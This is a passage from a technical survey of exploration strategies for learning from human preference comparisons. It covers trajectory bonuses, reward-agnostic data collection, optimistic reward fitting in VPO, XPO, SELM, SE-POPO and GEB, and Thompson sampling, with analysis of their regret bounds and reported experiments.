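The theory of exploration bonuses for trajectory comparisons largely starts with *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021). When the transitions are known, its algorithm is essentially Maximum-Informative-Pair with policies in place of responses. It compares policies by their average features, picks two, runs each once and asks which trajectory is better. Regret is again of order d√T/κ, regardless of the number of states and actions.

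The features don't have to be sums over steps. For example, the reward could depend on whether a robot knocked before it opened a door. The best action would then depend on the history as well as the current state.

The algorithm chooses policies by their average features, but each label is a preference between two particular trajectories. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore use two covariance matrices, one built from observed differences and one from average differences. On average, the observed differences carry at least as much information, but in an unlucky run they can carry less. Allowing for such runs adds a large term to the confidence radius, almost 300 with ten features, 10,000 rounds, δ = 5%, and weights and trajectory features of length at most 1.

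When the transitions are unknown, the learner estimates them from experience and gives each policy a second bonus. It simulates the policy in the estimated environment and adds up, over the steps,

min(2η, 4η √(U / N(s, a))).

Here N(s, a) is the number of times the learner has taken action a in state s, η is proportional to the largest possible trajectory reward, and U is H times the logarithm of the number of state-action pairs, plus a small term. With 100 states, five actions, ten steps and δ = 5%, the amount for a state-action pair stays at its cap of 2η for about 275 visits and takes about 110,000 visits to fall to 0.1η.

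The learner then picks the pair of policies that maximises the confidence radius times the norm of their difference, plus twice the transition bonus of each. It also adds the transition bonuses to the test for discarding policies, so it doesn't reject a policy merely because it has misjudged where the policy leads.

Having to learn the transitions adds two terms to the regret bound. If there are more states than steps, the larger is of order H^1.5 |S| √(|A|dT), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. In the example above, with ten features and trajectory rewards that differ by at most 1, the coefficient of √T is about 51 for the reward term and 22,000 for this transition term, ignoring constants and logarithms. Most of the exploration is therefore for learning the environment, yet the algorithm collects a label in every round.

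### Gathering trajectories before anyone labels them

The matrix Σ doesn't depend on the labels, so a learner can plan its comparisons without them. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build an algorithm called REGIME on this fact. It has four steps:

1. Explore the environment without any reward until the estimated transitions are accurate on average under every policy. In the estimated environment, find the two policies whose average features differ most in the norm, add their difference to Σ as if people had already compared them, and repeat N times. Then run each of the N pairs once in the real environment.
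2. Ask people to label all N pairs of trajectories.
3. Fit the reward by maximum likelihood.
4. Find the best policy for the fitted reward.

To end within ε of the best policy, REGIME needs the following numbers of trajectory pairs and labels, up to logarithms and factors such as the number of steps:

| | Trajectory pairs | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dueling RL | (\|S\|²\|A\|d + d²/κ²)/ε² | (\|S\|²\|A\|d + d²/κ²)/ε² |
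| REGIME | (\|S\|²\|A\|d + d²/κ²)/ε² | d²/(κ²ε²) |

REGIME doesn't need fewer trajectories than Dueling RL, but its label count doesn't depend on the environment. With 100 states, five actions, ten features and reward differences of at most 1, it needs about 0.5% as many labels as Dueling RL. If reward differences can reach 5, the d²/κ² term dominates both counts, and REGIME needs only 18% fewer labels. So the separation helps most when the environment is harder to learn than the reward.

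Collecting trajectories before asking for any labels also has practical advantages. Labellers needn't wait while a robot gathers experience, and many of them can work at once. Engineers can tune the exploration and the final training without involving labellers again. Since the trajectories don't depend on any reward, they can be reused for a second task whose reward is linear in the same features.

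The drawback is that REGIME never discards bad policies and has no regret guarantee, which matters if bad trajectories cause damage. The table omits a factor of H⁵ from REGIME's label bound.

With very many states, the |S|² term makes the trajectory count too large to be useful. Zhan and colleagues remove this term for linear environments, in which the next state's probabilities are also linear in the features. REGIME uses the estimated transitions only to predict average features. Each coordinate of φ(π) is the value of π under an artificial reward equal to that coordinate at one step and zero at all others, and standard methods can estimate such values directly. The trajectory count then grows like d⁶ for a natural class of policies, while the label count stays the same.

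Long trajectories make κ smaller. If each step can earn up to 1, the rewards of two ten-step trajectories can differ by 10, so 1/κ is about 22,000. Labellers could instead compare two actions in the same state, judging each by how well things would go if the agent acted optimally afterwards. Then κ depends only on how much reward a single bad action can lose. If that is at most 1, 1/κ drops to about 5.1. But labellers would have to know what optimal behaviour would achieve from that state, which is much harder than judging which of two finished clips looks better.

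### Nobody can search all the policies

Both algorithms need to find the pair of policies with the largest norm. With 16 responses, a program can check all 120 pairs, but Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) argue in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the search over policies is computationally intractable, even with finitely many states and known transitions. They credit this point to earlier work by Efroni, Merlis and Mannor.

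A policy can be described by how often it visits each state-action pair, and the possible visit frequencies form a convex set with flat sides. Expected reward is linear in these frequencies, so ordinary planning can maximise it efficiently. The norm of a difference in average features is convex in them, and maximising a convex function over such a set is NP-hard in general. The maximum is at a corner of the set, but a corner can be better than all its neighbours without being the best. The corners correspond to policies that always take the same action in a given state, and there are usually too many to check one by one. Even 22 states with five actions each allow 2.4 quadrillion such policies.

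A local search may well find a good pair, but the proofs assume that the learner finds the best one.

### A bonus for single steps

The difficulty disappears if the bonus belongs to individual state-action pairs, because it then adds up along a trajectory like any other reward. The PO-RLHF approach of Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, works this way. It builds Σ from the feature vectors of the state-action pairs that the agent has visited, not from differences. The bonus is

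1/(1 − γ) if φ(s, a)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(s, a) is at least a chosen threshold, and 0 otherwise,

where γ is the discount factor, by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. If no step earns more than 1, then 1/(1 − γ) is the most that any trajectory can earn. With γ = 0.9, it is 10. Reaching an under-explored pair is therefore worth at least as much as any known reward. In a state with under-explored actions, the policy simply picks one of them at random.

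This bonus depends on where the agent has been rather than on what people have compared. The labels still depend on exploration, because in each phase people compare trajectories from the policies so far with trajectories from a fixed baseline policy. The algorithm then refits the reward and updates the policy many times on the estimated reward plus the bonus, without collecting more labels.

The guarantee assumes that subtracting the baseline trajectory doesn't cancel any relevant feature direction. This fails if a feature has the same total in every trajectory. Random trajectory lengths help, because even a feature that equals 1 at every step then has different totals. The bound is weak because the part of the shortfall due to reward errors shrinks only as the inverse fourth root of the number of labels per phase. Combining this with the exploration term gives about 1/ε⁶ labels per phase,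 compared with 1/ε² in total for REGIME.

Du and colleagues tested the algorithm on a maze-like problem with 22 states and five actions, where only a chain of correct actions leads to the large reward. It did about as well as a similar algorithm that saw the true rewards. They argue that this helps explain why RLHF needs little human feedback, since the labeled share of trajectories shrinks like 1/T, where T is now the number of policy updates per phase. But their settings imply 75,000 labels for 110 state-action pairs. The labeled share is small (about 0.25% with 200 updates per phase) because the algorithm runs about 30 million trajectories.

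### Randomising the reward instead

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues still use the uncertainty about feature differences but do not maximise it. In each round, their algorithm draws random reward weights from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance c²Σ⁻¹, an approach called Thompson sampling. It then trains a policy for that reward with any standard reinforcement learning method. People compare a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous round's policy.

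The random weights vary most in directions that past comparisons cover poorly, so the learner sometimes greatly overrates an unfamiliar kind of trajectory and tries it. The proof shows that in each round, with probability at least 8.6%, the drawn weights are as optimistic as the best case in the confidence ellipsoid. This happens often enough for the usual regret argument to work, but the resulting bound has a larger constant and an extra factor of √d.

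Regret is of order √(d³T/κ), up to logarithmic factors, which is lower than Dueling RL's d√T/κ when 1/κ exceeds d. The better dependence on κ comes from a newer confidence set, not from the randomness, so a bonus could probably benefit from it too. A second version ignores reward during collection by drawing the weights around zero instead of θ̂. It needs about d³/(κε²) labels to find a policy within ε of the best, compared with d²/(κ²ε²) for REGIME.

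These bounds count rounds of comparison, but not the experience that the training method uses to deal with the unknown transitions. The algorithm calls this method as a subroutine in every round.

Another version reduces the work for labellers. It collects pairs of trajectories without labels until the determinant of the covariance matrix would have grown by a fixed factor. It then selects pairs from the batch one at a time, always taking the one that increases the determinant most, and stops once the selected pairs provide as much information as labelling the whole batch. With ten features, 10,000 rounds, λ close to 1 and a growth factor of 2, there are at most about 100 batches. The method can select the same pair repeatedly, which makes sense only if repeated labels are independent, and one person asked the same question twice will probably give the same answer.

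No method can guarantee regret of order √T with fewer than order T labels in the worst case, so only experiments can show a saving. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested their algorithms on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with a simulated labeller. All versions performed about as well as training on the true reward. They used at most 150 labels, with the version that selected pairs using the fewest, whereas training on the true reward queried it 4.9 million times. However, the new algorithms apparently used far more simulated experience, because they made 30 policy updates in each of 30 rounds, while training on the true reward ran for 50 iterations. Balancing a pole is also an easy task, and the researchers list harder tasks and real human feedback as future work.

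### Disagreement between networks

Agents that learn from neural reward models usually have no fixed features from which to compute a norm. They can instead train several reward networks on the same labels and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example called RUNE. It trains three networks from different random starting points and rewards the agent with their average prediction plus their standard deviation times a small coefficient that shrinks during training.

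With 500 labels from a simulated labeller, the bonus raised the final success rate on simulated robot-arm tasks from 80% to 100% for closing a door and from 86% to 99% for closing a window. With 1,000 labels, the agent learned to close the door perfectly with or without the bonus. The evidence is weak because each figure averages only five runs. The 80% has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

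RUNE measures disagreement about single steps, so it has the same problem as the norm of a single response. The networks' predictions may keep differing by a constant added to every step's reward, because that constant cancels when clips of equal length are compared. Liang and colleagues restrict predictions to between −1 and 1, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

A more recent agent, *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), also estimates uncertainty about the environment. It trains ensembles that predict rewards, transitions and long-run value. At each step it considers many action sequences, scores each by predicted return plus a multiple of each ensemble's uncertainty, and takes the first action of the best one. These uncertainty bonuses resemble the two in Dueling RL, with a third for what happens beyond the planning horizon. When choosing pairs to be labelled, the agent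 also favours those with high predicted reward and high reward uncertainty. Once it has used up its label budget, it stops planning and follows a learned policy.

They compared versions of the agent on ten robot-arm tasks, again with a simulated labeller. The success rates are averages over all of training, so faster learning raises them.

| Agent | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| UBP2 | 76.1% |
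| without reward uncertainty in planning | 75.5% |
| without value uncertainty in planning | 74.3% |
| without transition uncertainty in planning | 69.8% |
| without optimistic choice of pairs to label | 69.3% |
| without any of the four | 62.6% |
| Meta-Reward-Net, an earlier method with no model of the environment | 61.6% |
| RUNE | 60.8% |

Uncertainty clearly helps overall, but removing the reward bonus from planning lowers the score by only 0.6 points, well within the noise for five runs per task. On the door-opening task, the agent did better without the bonus (84.5% against 70.7%). Uncertainty about transitions mattered more for choosing actions, while reward uncertainty seems to have been more useful for deciding what to ask. This fits REGIME's separation of the two problems, but the rule for choosing pairs also uses predicted reward, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of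 uncertainty.

Nabail and colleagues also prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, assuming that the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated and that the planner always finds the best action sequence. They model rewards and transitions with Gaussian processes in the proof, although the agent uses neural ensembles, and they acknowledge that the proof explains little about how preference labels make the reward model accurate.

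## Comparison with optimism built into reward fitting

Every bonus so far depends on an explicit measure of uncertainty, such as a norm, a visit count or the disagreement between networks. Three algorithms from May 2024 instead change the reward fit so that rewards the data leave uncertain come out high. They then train the policy on the fitted reward without adding a bonus. The algorithms are VPO, from *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024); XPO, from *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024); and SELM, from *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024).

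### Adding the best achievable value to the fit

Let V(r) be the highest value that any policy could reach if r were the true reward:

V(r) = the maximum over π of E[r(x, a)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Ordinary fitting picks the reward function with the highest log-likelihood ℓ(r). VPO picks the one that maximises ℓ(r) + αV(r), where the positive constant α sets the strength of the optimism. Among reward functions that explain the labels equally well, this selects the one under which some policy would do best, and the learner then adopts that policy. As with the norm bonus, later comparisons should correct any reward that the fit set too high. (With a minus sign in front of α, the same method is pessimistic and suits fixed data.)

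Choices do not determine the absolute level of reward, so the fit could raise V(r) without limit by adding a constant to every reward. Cen and colleagues therefore choose a baseline policy, which they call the calibration policy, and require its average reward to be zero. V(r) then measures how much the best policy could improve on the baseline. The baseline's average feature vector plays the same role here as the reference vector v does in the norm.

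### The extra term in the DPO loss

The maximum inside V(r) looks expensive to compute, but the closed form behind DPO removes it. If π is the best policy for r, then r(x, a) = β log(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) + β log Z(x) for every response, and V(r) is the average of β log Z(x) over prompts. Now average both sides of the formula for r over the baseline's responses. The left side is zero, so

V(r) = −β E[log(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x))], with a drawn from the baseline policy.

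Maximising V(r) therefore means lowering the probability of the baseline's responses. The VPO loss is the DPO loss plus αβ times the average of log π(a|x) over those responses.

If the baseline is the reference policy, V(r) equals β KL(π_ref ‖ π), so the term rewards distance from the reference policy. The term does not use past comparisons, which affect the objective only through the DPO loss. That loss rises when the policy contradicts the labels and stays the same when the policy changes in a way that no label bears on.

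XPO uses the reference policy as its baseline. It also draws the second response of every comparison from that policy and reuses those responses to compute the optimism term, so an existing DPO program needs only a one-line change. Zhang and colleagues derive the same term differently for SELM. They start from the highest reward of any response, subtract the average reward of the reference policy's responses and include the KL penalty. After each round, SELM makes the latest policy the new reference. To label data, it ranks one new response to each prompt with the two already in the dataset and keeps the best and the worst.

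### Confidence sets without a radius

A reward function that maximises ℓ(r) + αV(r) must have the highest V(r) of all the reward functions that fit the labels at least as well. Otherwise, one with a higher V(r) would give a larger sum. The method is therefore optimistic over a confidence set, like the norm bonus, but α determines the size of the set indirectly, so nobody has to compute a radius.

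The two approaches still give different bonuses. Suppose that the reward is linear, that all past comparisons were close, and that the fit includes a small penalty on the weights. Near its peak, the penalised log-likelihood is then about

ℓ(θ̂) − (θ − θ̂)ᵀΣ(θ − θ̂)/8.

For a policy with average feature vector φ̄, the most favourable compromise between fit and value moves the weights from θ̂ by 4αΣ⁻¹(φ̄ − v). Substituting this back shows that the learner picks the policy with the highest

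estimated value + 2α × (the squared norm of φ̄ − v).

The bonus is proportional to the squared norm, whereas the usual one is c times the norm. In the two-feature example with ten comparisons on politeness, a unit difference in accuracy gets 11 times the bonus of a unit difference in politeness, compared with 3.3 times under the usual bonus. By the elliptical potential lemma, the squared norms add up to at most about d log T. Cen and colleagues let α grow roughly like √(T/d), so the total bonus is of order √(dT), up to logarithms.

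The calculation assumes that the learner finds the best fit. The objective in plain logistic regression has a single peak, but V(r) is convex in the weights, so adding it can create several. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the search to become harder as β shrinks.

The guarantees also have large constants. For linear rewards with the reference policy as baseline, the regret bound for VPO is of order exp(2C + C/β) √(dT), where C bounds the length of the weight vector. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 163,000. The bound for XPO has no factor exponential in 1/β. After T comparisons, its best policy falls short by at most about R exp(2R) d/√T, where R is the largest reward difference. For large R, exp(2R) is roughly 1/κ², while the norm-based bounds contain a single factor of 1/κ.

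XPO's main theorem, however, isn't restricted to linear rewards. It uses a coverability coefficient in place of the number of features. This coefficient measures how well one fixed distribution over responses could cover every policy under consideration. The theorem also holds for sequences of actions in an unknown environment, provided that the transitions are deterministic.

In simulations with ten features and 50 responses, VPO with a well-chosen α had slightly higher regret than maximum-likelihood fitting in the first hundred rounds, but lower regret in the long run. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, XPO scored about two points higher than DPO with the same data on two chat benchmarks. Xie and colleagues caution that changing the random seed alone can shift such scores by three or four points.

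### When the sampled pairs miss the uncertainty

VPO is optimistic about responses whose reward is uncertain relative to the baseline, but it draws both responses in a comparison from the current policy. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show how badly this can go with one prompt and three responses:

| Response | True reward | Probability under the reference policy | Probability under the baseline |
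|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 1 | 1/3 | more than 1/2 |
| a₁ | 0 | 1/3 | less than 1/4 |
| a₂ | 0 | 1/3 | less than 1/4 |

The first policy is uniform, so there is a 4/9 chance that neither of the first two draws is a₀. Any label then compares only a₁ and a₂, and the log-likelihood depends only on the difference between their rewards. It does not constrain a₀'s reward or the overall level of the other two. Since the baseline mostly produces a₀, the best policy's advantage over the baseline is largest when a₀ gets the lowest allowed reward, 0, and a₁ or a₂ gets the highest, r_max. The fit therefore assigns these rewards for any positive α, because they don't conflict with any label.

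The next policy then produces a₀ with probability below exp(−r_max/β). It compares a₁ with a₂ again, so both remain as uncertain relative to a₀ as before, and the next fit gives the same result. Li and Yan prove that if r_max/β is at least 3, then with probability at least 16%, every policy after the first falls short of the best by at least 1/2 for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds. With r_max = 1, that is about 11,000 rounds for β = 0.1 and about 243 million for β = 0.05.

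In this example, optimism does worse than no optimism. Without the extra term, and with a small penalty on the rewards, the fit places a₀ midway between the other two. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, a₀ still has a probability of about 3% after one comparison of a₁ with a₂, so it would probably appear in a comparison within a few dozen rounds. A rule that picks pairs by their norm, such as Maximum-Informative-Pair, would find a₀ sooner. With one-hot features and λ = 1, ten comparisons of a₁ with a₂ reduce the norm of that pair to 0.31, while the norm of a₀ against either one is still 1.23, so the rule would pick a pair containing a₀ next.

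The example needs an unusual baseline. If the baseline were the reference policy, as in VPO's simulations, it would give each response a probability of 1/3, and the proof would no longer apply. But Xie and colleagues had already warned that drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent exploration when β is small, even if the reference policy covers the good responses well. XPO therefore takes its second response from the reference policy.

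### When the baseline always loses

When one response is drawn from the current policy and the other from the baseline, each comparison tests the reward difference that the algorithm is optimistic about. Li and Yan's second example shows that this sampling scheme can still fail if the baseline is fixed and poor. In this example, the true rewards are 0 for a₀, r_max for a₁ and r_max − 2 for a₂. The reference policy, which is also the baseline, produces a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/M each and a₀ otherwise.

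Almost every comparison is then between a₀ and one of the good responses. With r_max = 10, a₁ beats a₀ 99.995% of the time and a₂ beats it 99.97% of the time. As long as a₀ never wins, the likelihood and the optimism term are both highest when a₁ and a₂ have the largest possible reward. The fit therefore assigns r_max to both, and the policy produces them equally often, although a₁'s true reward is higher by 2.

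With probability at least 1/64, this failure continues for the smaller of M and exp(r_max)/2 rounds. With r_max = 10 and M = 10,000, that is 10,000 rounds. The theorem's lower bound on the loss is only 0.01 per round because it covers every β up to 1. With β = 0.1, the loss is about 0.93. M limits how long the failure must last, since after about M rounds the reference policy is likely to have supplied a good response for comparison. An exponentially long failure therefore requires a reference policy that almost never produces a good response.

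A direct comparison of a₁ with a₂ would be far more useful, because a₁ would win 88% of the time. A learner that chose both responses to maximize the norm would make that comparison. With λ = 1 and 100 comparisons of each good response with a₀, the norm is 0.10 for each of those pairs and 0.14 for a₁ against a₂. The difference is small because Σ counts the nearly certain labels in full. Under the slope-weighted matrix H, a₁ against a₂ would still count as almost untested.

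Something similar seems to happen in language models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, ran DPO in several rounds with two ways of choosing the second response. When the second response came from the current policy, the final model beat the original model in 91.2% of comparisons. When it came from the reference policy, the final model won 89.4%, and the distribution of rewards barely changed between the second and third rounds. This is consistent with the labels having become too predictable to add much information, although the difference in win rate is small.

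### Letting the baseline move

Li and Yan's remedy is to use the latest policy as the baseline, so the baseline changes every round. In round t, people compare a response from the previous policy with one from the current policy. The learner adds the label to its data and fits the reward optimistically relative to the current policy, which gives the next policy. Each new policy therefore favours responses whose reward is uncertain relative to the policy before it, and the next comparison is between these two policies.

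This resolves both examples. In the first example, if the current policy produces only a₁ and a₂, the optimistic fit now raises the reward of a₀, because no label limits how much better a₀ might be. The next policy produces a₀, and people compare it with a₁ or a₂. In the second, the baseline soon produces good responses itself, so people compare a₁ with a₂.

The two-policy algorithm of Xiong and colleagues follows the same principle, but it uses the norm instead of the reward fit to find its second policy. Li and Yan group SELM with XPO as having a fixed baseline, but SELM's published pseudocode replaces the reference policy after every round, so their second example doesn't directly apply to it.

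The new algorithm's regret is of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), multiplied by a polynomial in the number of responses, r_max and log T. The exponent is 0.52 for β = 0.1 and 0.67 for β = 1, so regret grows somewhat faster than √T. However, no factor is exponential in r_max or 1/β. A poor reference policy multiplies the regret by a factor of M^β, which is only 2.5 for M = 10,000 and β = 0.1. Li and Yan conjecture that any algorithm without exponential factors must have a slower rate in T, but they do not prove it.

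The theorem covers one prompt and a fixed list of A responses, each with its own reward. The bound grows as A², so it is useless for the set of all responses a language model could write. Even with 16 responses, r_max = 5 and β = 0, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 160,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a linear reward, the number of features would presumably replace the number of responses, but the proof does not establish this because it uses a separate count of comparisons for each pair.

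### Optimism about win probabilities

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, removes the exponential dependence on the reward range, which Xie and colleagues describe as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. Chen and colleagues trace the dependence to the step that converts errors in predicted win probabilities into errors in reward. That step divides by the slope of the logistic function, which is about exp(−R) for a pair whose rewards differ by R, so the conversion is harmless for evenly matched pairs.

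SE-POPO therefore makes two changes. First, it replaces V(r) with the probability, under the fitted reward, that the policy's response beats one from a separate sampling policy. A probability can't exceed 1, so widening the reward gap when the policy already wins easily adds little to the fitting objective. Second, it runs in about R stages and uses each stage's policy as the sampling policy for the next, which keeps the sampling policy competitive.

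Even if the first sampling policy is poor, the learner can improve on it by a fixed amount. A response that wins 73% of comparisons against the sampler's responses is better by 1 unit of reward, and the learner can reach that win rate without measuring large reward differences. Once the sampler is good enough that the policy's responses are at most 1 unit better than the sampler's, a lemma bounds their shortfall in reward by 20R times their shortfall in win probability, which removes the factor of exp(R).

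In total, the algorithm needs a number of comparisons proportional to R⁷/ε² to come within ε of the best policy, while XPO's bound implies a number proportional to R² exp(4R)/ε². For R = 5, the numerators are about 78,000 and 12 billion. The comparison with norm-based algorithms is less favourable, since their 1/κ² is only about 22,500 at R = 5. Ignoring constants, R⁷ stays larger than 1/κ² until R is between 6 and 7. The κ measured on Llama-3-8B-Instruct corresponds to a range of about 5, just below this crossover.

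The main theorem also assumes that the win probability, rather than the reward, is linear in features of the pair, which a logistic function of θ·z is not. It lets β shrink faster than 1/√T. Chen and colleagues extend the result to more general models by replacing d with a complexity measure.

The full objective requires fresh responses from the policy at every training step, which proved too slow, so the experiments drop the part that uses them and keep only the average of σ(−β log(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x))) over the sampler's responses. This is XPO's term passed through a logistic function, which weakens the term's effect on a response once its probability has moved far from its starting value. Dropping the other part changes the bonus by at most β/2 times a KL divergence, so the theory still holds for small β.

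After three rounds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a simulated labeller, SE-POPO won 73.3% of comparisons on held-out prompts, against 72.4% for DPO with the same number of rounds. XPO's win rate was between the two. On a standard chat benchmark that corrects for length, SE-POPO led DPO by four points, but its responses were also about 4% longer. Chen and colleagues suspect that the exploration term causes the added length, because lowering the probability of the sampler's responses encourages longer ones. The gains on held-out prompts are smaller than the seed-to-seed variation that Xie and colleagues report for chat benchmarks.

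### When the term pulls back towards the reference policy

Li and colleagues, who propose the general exploratory bonus (GEB), argue that adding V(r) to the fit doesn't produce optimism. They prove that with the usual KL penalty, fitting with or without V(r) leads to the same policies. They also prove that V(r) draws the policy towards the reference policy when the KL penalty is replaced with certain other measures of distance between policies.

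The derivation writes the reward in terms of the policy and lets the normalising constant cancel. With the penalty β KL(π ‖ π_ref), this amounts to setting r = β log(π/π_ref). The best policy for that reward is π itself. Its value V(r) is the average of β log(π/π_ref) minus the penalty, which equals the same average, so V(r) is zero for every policy and can't influence the fit. If the penalty uses KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead, the same steps turn the bonus V(r) into a multiple of −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is greatest when the two policies are identical, whereas XPO's term has the opposite sign.

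The result therefore depends on how one fixes the free constant in the reward. VPO and SELM measure reward relative to a baseline, which restores the missing term. Let u = π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x). With the swapped penalty and the reference policy as baseline, the bonus becomes β times the average of log u + 1/u − 1 over the reference policy's responses. This is zero if the policies agree and positive otherwise, so it pushes the policy away from the reference. The same holds for the other penalties in this family. The proofs are a good reason not to add V(r) without a baseline, but they don't show that the terms in VPO, XPO and SELM fail. Li and colleagues count the implemented versions of all three as special cases of GEB.

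GEB requires the bonus to raise a response's probability more strongly if earlier policies rarely produced that response. How often all the earlier policies would have produced it is hard to compute, so GEB uses the reference policy's probability instead. Many formulas satisfy this condition. With the KL penalty, one adds the average of −π(a|x) over the reference policy's responses, and another adds the average of 1/π(a|x). In practice, the algorithm applies the bonus only to responses that lost their comparison, so that it doesn't lower the probability of winners.

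Li and colleagues tested three versions on a Llama model and a Mistral model, again for three rounds with a simulated labeller. With the KL penalty, the best version raised the win rate on held-out prompts from 73.1% to 75.0% for Llama and from 78.4% to 81.0% for Mistral. On Llama, two of the three earlier terms did worse than plain DPO. V(r) without a baseline matched DPO exactly under the KL penalty, as the proof implies, and did worse than DPO under a penalty based on the Hellinger distance (68.2% against 71.1% for Llama).

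Another experiment, which is more informative about exploration, used 12,000 mathematics problems that the reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, had failed to solve in two attempts. Given 16 attempts at each test problem, the model trained with DPO solved 57% on average across three benchmarks, and the GEB versions solved 62% to 63%. The larger gain suggests that these terms are most useful when good responses are rare under the reference policy. But a program labelled the answers as correct or incorrect, so the result may not hold for noisy judgements of quality.

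### What the norm tracks and these terms do not

The norm of a feature difference depends on which comparisons people have made. Suppose a reference policy produces responses b and c equally often, and people have compared b with a third response, a, 1,000 times but have never seen c. With one-hot features and λ = 1, the norm is 0.03 for b against a and 1.22 for c against a. But if the current policy also gives b and c equal probabilities, the extra term in XPO affects both equally.

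The gradient of V(r) contains no information about past comparisons, which has to come from fitting the labels. For a linear reward, this gradient is φ̄ − v, the difference between the average features of the policy and the baseline. A training step on this term alone strengthens whatever already distinguishes the policy from the baseline, and does nothing if the two are the same. If the difference is (0.6, 0.8) in politeness and accuracy, the step changes the two weights in the ratio 3 to 4. The fully optimised fit moves along Σ⁻¹(φ̄ − v) instead. After ten comparisons on politeness, that vector is (0.05, 0.8), which is almost entirely about accuracy. The factor Σ⁻¹ appears because fitting the labels gradually pulls the politeness weight back. A large network that trains for a limited number of steps in each round may stop well before it reaches the fully optimised fit.

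These terms also don't measure how informative a particular pair would be. They affect which responses the policy generates, but they can't be used to choose the best pair from a list or to skip a label that would teach little. In Li and Yan's examples, a learner with the right kind of optimism still requests labels for the wrong pairs.

The optimism terms need no feature map or covariance matrix. This saves little memory, since a matrix for 4,096 features has 17 million entries and the language model has billions of parameters. It matters more that the features can change. XPO and its relatives let the whole network learn and need only the probabilities of responses that the algorithm has already generated. Developers still have to tune the strength of the term, as they do with c. In the GEB experiments, the term worked when it was between a millionth and a hundredth of the size of the main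 loss.

A developer could use both methods, since one shapes what the policy generates and the other selects among finished responses. The term in the loss would make rare kinds of response more common, and the developer would use a norm computed from a frozen copy of the network to choose which of them people compare.

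## Comparison with randomised reward models and optimal design

Bonuses and optimistic fitting both deliberately overrate uncertain responses. In Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, the learner instead explores by drawing one plausible reward model at random in each round and acting as if it were true. Optimal design involves no randomness and ignores reward. Before collecting any labels, the learner works out which comparisons will leave the least uncertainty. Both methods use the same matrix Σ that defines the norm.

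### Acting on a random draw

With a linear reward, the random weight vector θ̃ comes from the same normal distribution as in the version for trajectories, with mean θ̂ and covariance c²Σ⁻¹. The learner picks the response with the highest reward under θ̃. For any one pair with feature difference z, the drawn reward difference is

θ̃·z = θ̂·z + g × c √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z),

where g is a standard normal random number. The last term is the usual exploration bonus multiplied by g, so it is a penalty as often as a bonus. The learner therefore explores the same directions as with a bonus, but it never has to search for the largest norm.

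In the earlier list of four responses, the fitted model rated A highest. C and D trailed A by 0.7 but had untested features, and B was clearly worse. With c = 1, A ranks first in about 67% of random draws, C in 18%, D in 15%, and B in almost none. In practice, this excludes B without an explicit test for discarding responses.

### Two draws for a pair, and a feel-good term

Double Thompson sampling draws two weight vectors independently and shows the best response under each, since a comparison needs two responses. In the example, both draws pick the same response about half the time, and a label for that pair would provide no information. If the learner redraws the second vector until the responses differ, it shows A with C in 52% of rounds, A with D in 42% and C with D in only 6%. Maximum-Informative-Pair would show C with D every time.

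The original version, from 2016, counted wins between the options on a fixed list, so it could not handle new responses to every prompt. Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, extended posterior sampling to linear rewards and changing lists. They also altered the distribution of the draws, because plain Thompson sampling has a theoretical weakness. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which it selects optimistic models too rarely. Widening all the draws fixes this, but adds a factor of √d to the regret bound. The feel-good version makes optimistic weight vectors more likely instead:

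density of θ ∝ prior(θ) × likelihood(θ)^η × exp(μ G(θ)).

Here η and μ are positive constants. G(θ) sums, over past rounds, the highest reward that θ gives to any response on the list minus the reward it gives to the response that the other draw picked. The term μG(θ) resembles αV(r) in VPO, except that its baseline is the opponent's response, which changes along with the learner. Subtracting the opponent's reward avoids cross terms in the regret proof that are hard to bound.

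With η = 1/4 and μ = 1/(10 exp(B) √T), the average regret over runs is of order exp(B) d√T, up to logarithms, where B is the upper limit on the length of θ*. For B = 5 and feature vectors of length at most 1, exp(B) is 148, while the factor 1/κ in the bound for Maximum-Informative-Pair is 22,028. Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than order d√T when the feature vectors on the list fill a ball. (*High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* (2026) takes up guarantees that hold in nearly every run, not just on average.)

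The algorithm can sample from this distribution only approximately. It uses Langevin dynamics, which takes repeated gradient steps on the log-density and adds random noise to each step. In simulations with 32 options, 5 to 15 features and 2,500 rounds, the algorithm had much lower regret than Maximum-Informative-Pair, the joint rule and COLSTIM, even though each of these used the best of four settings. It also did well with μ = 0, which removes the feel-good term. The simulations therefore support drawing two reward models, but they don't show that the feel-good term is necessary.

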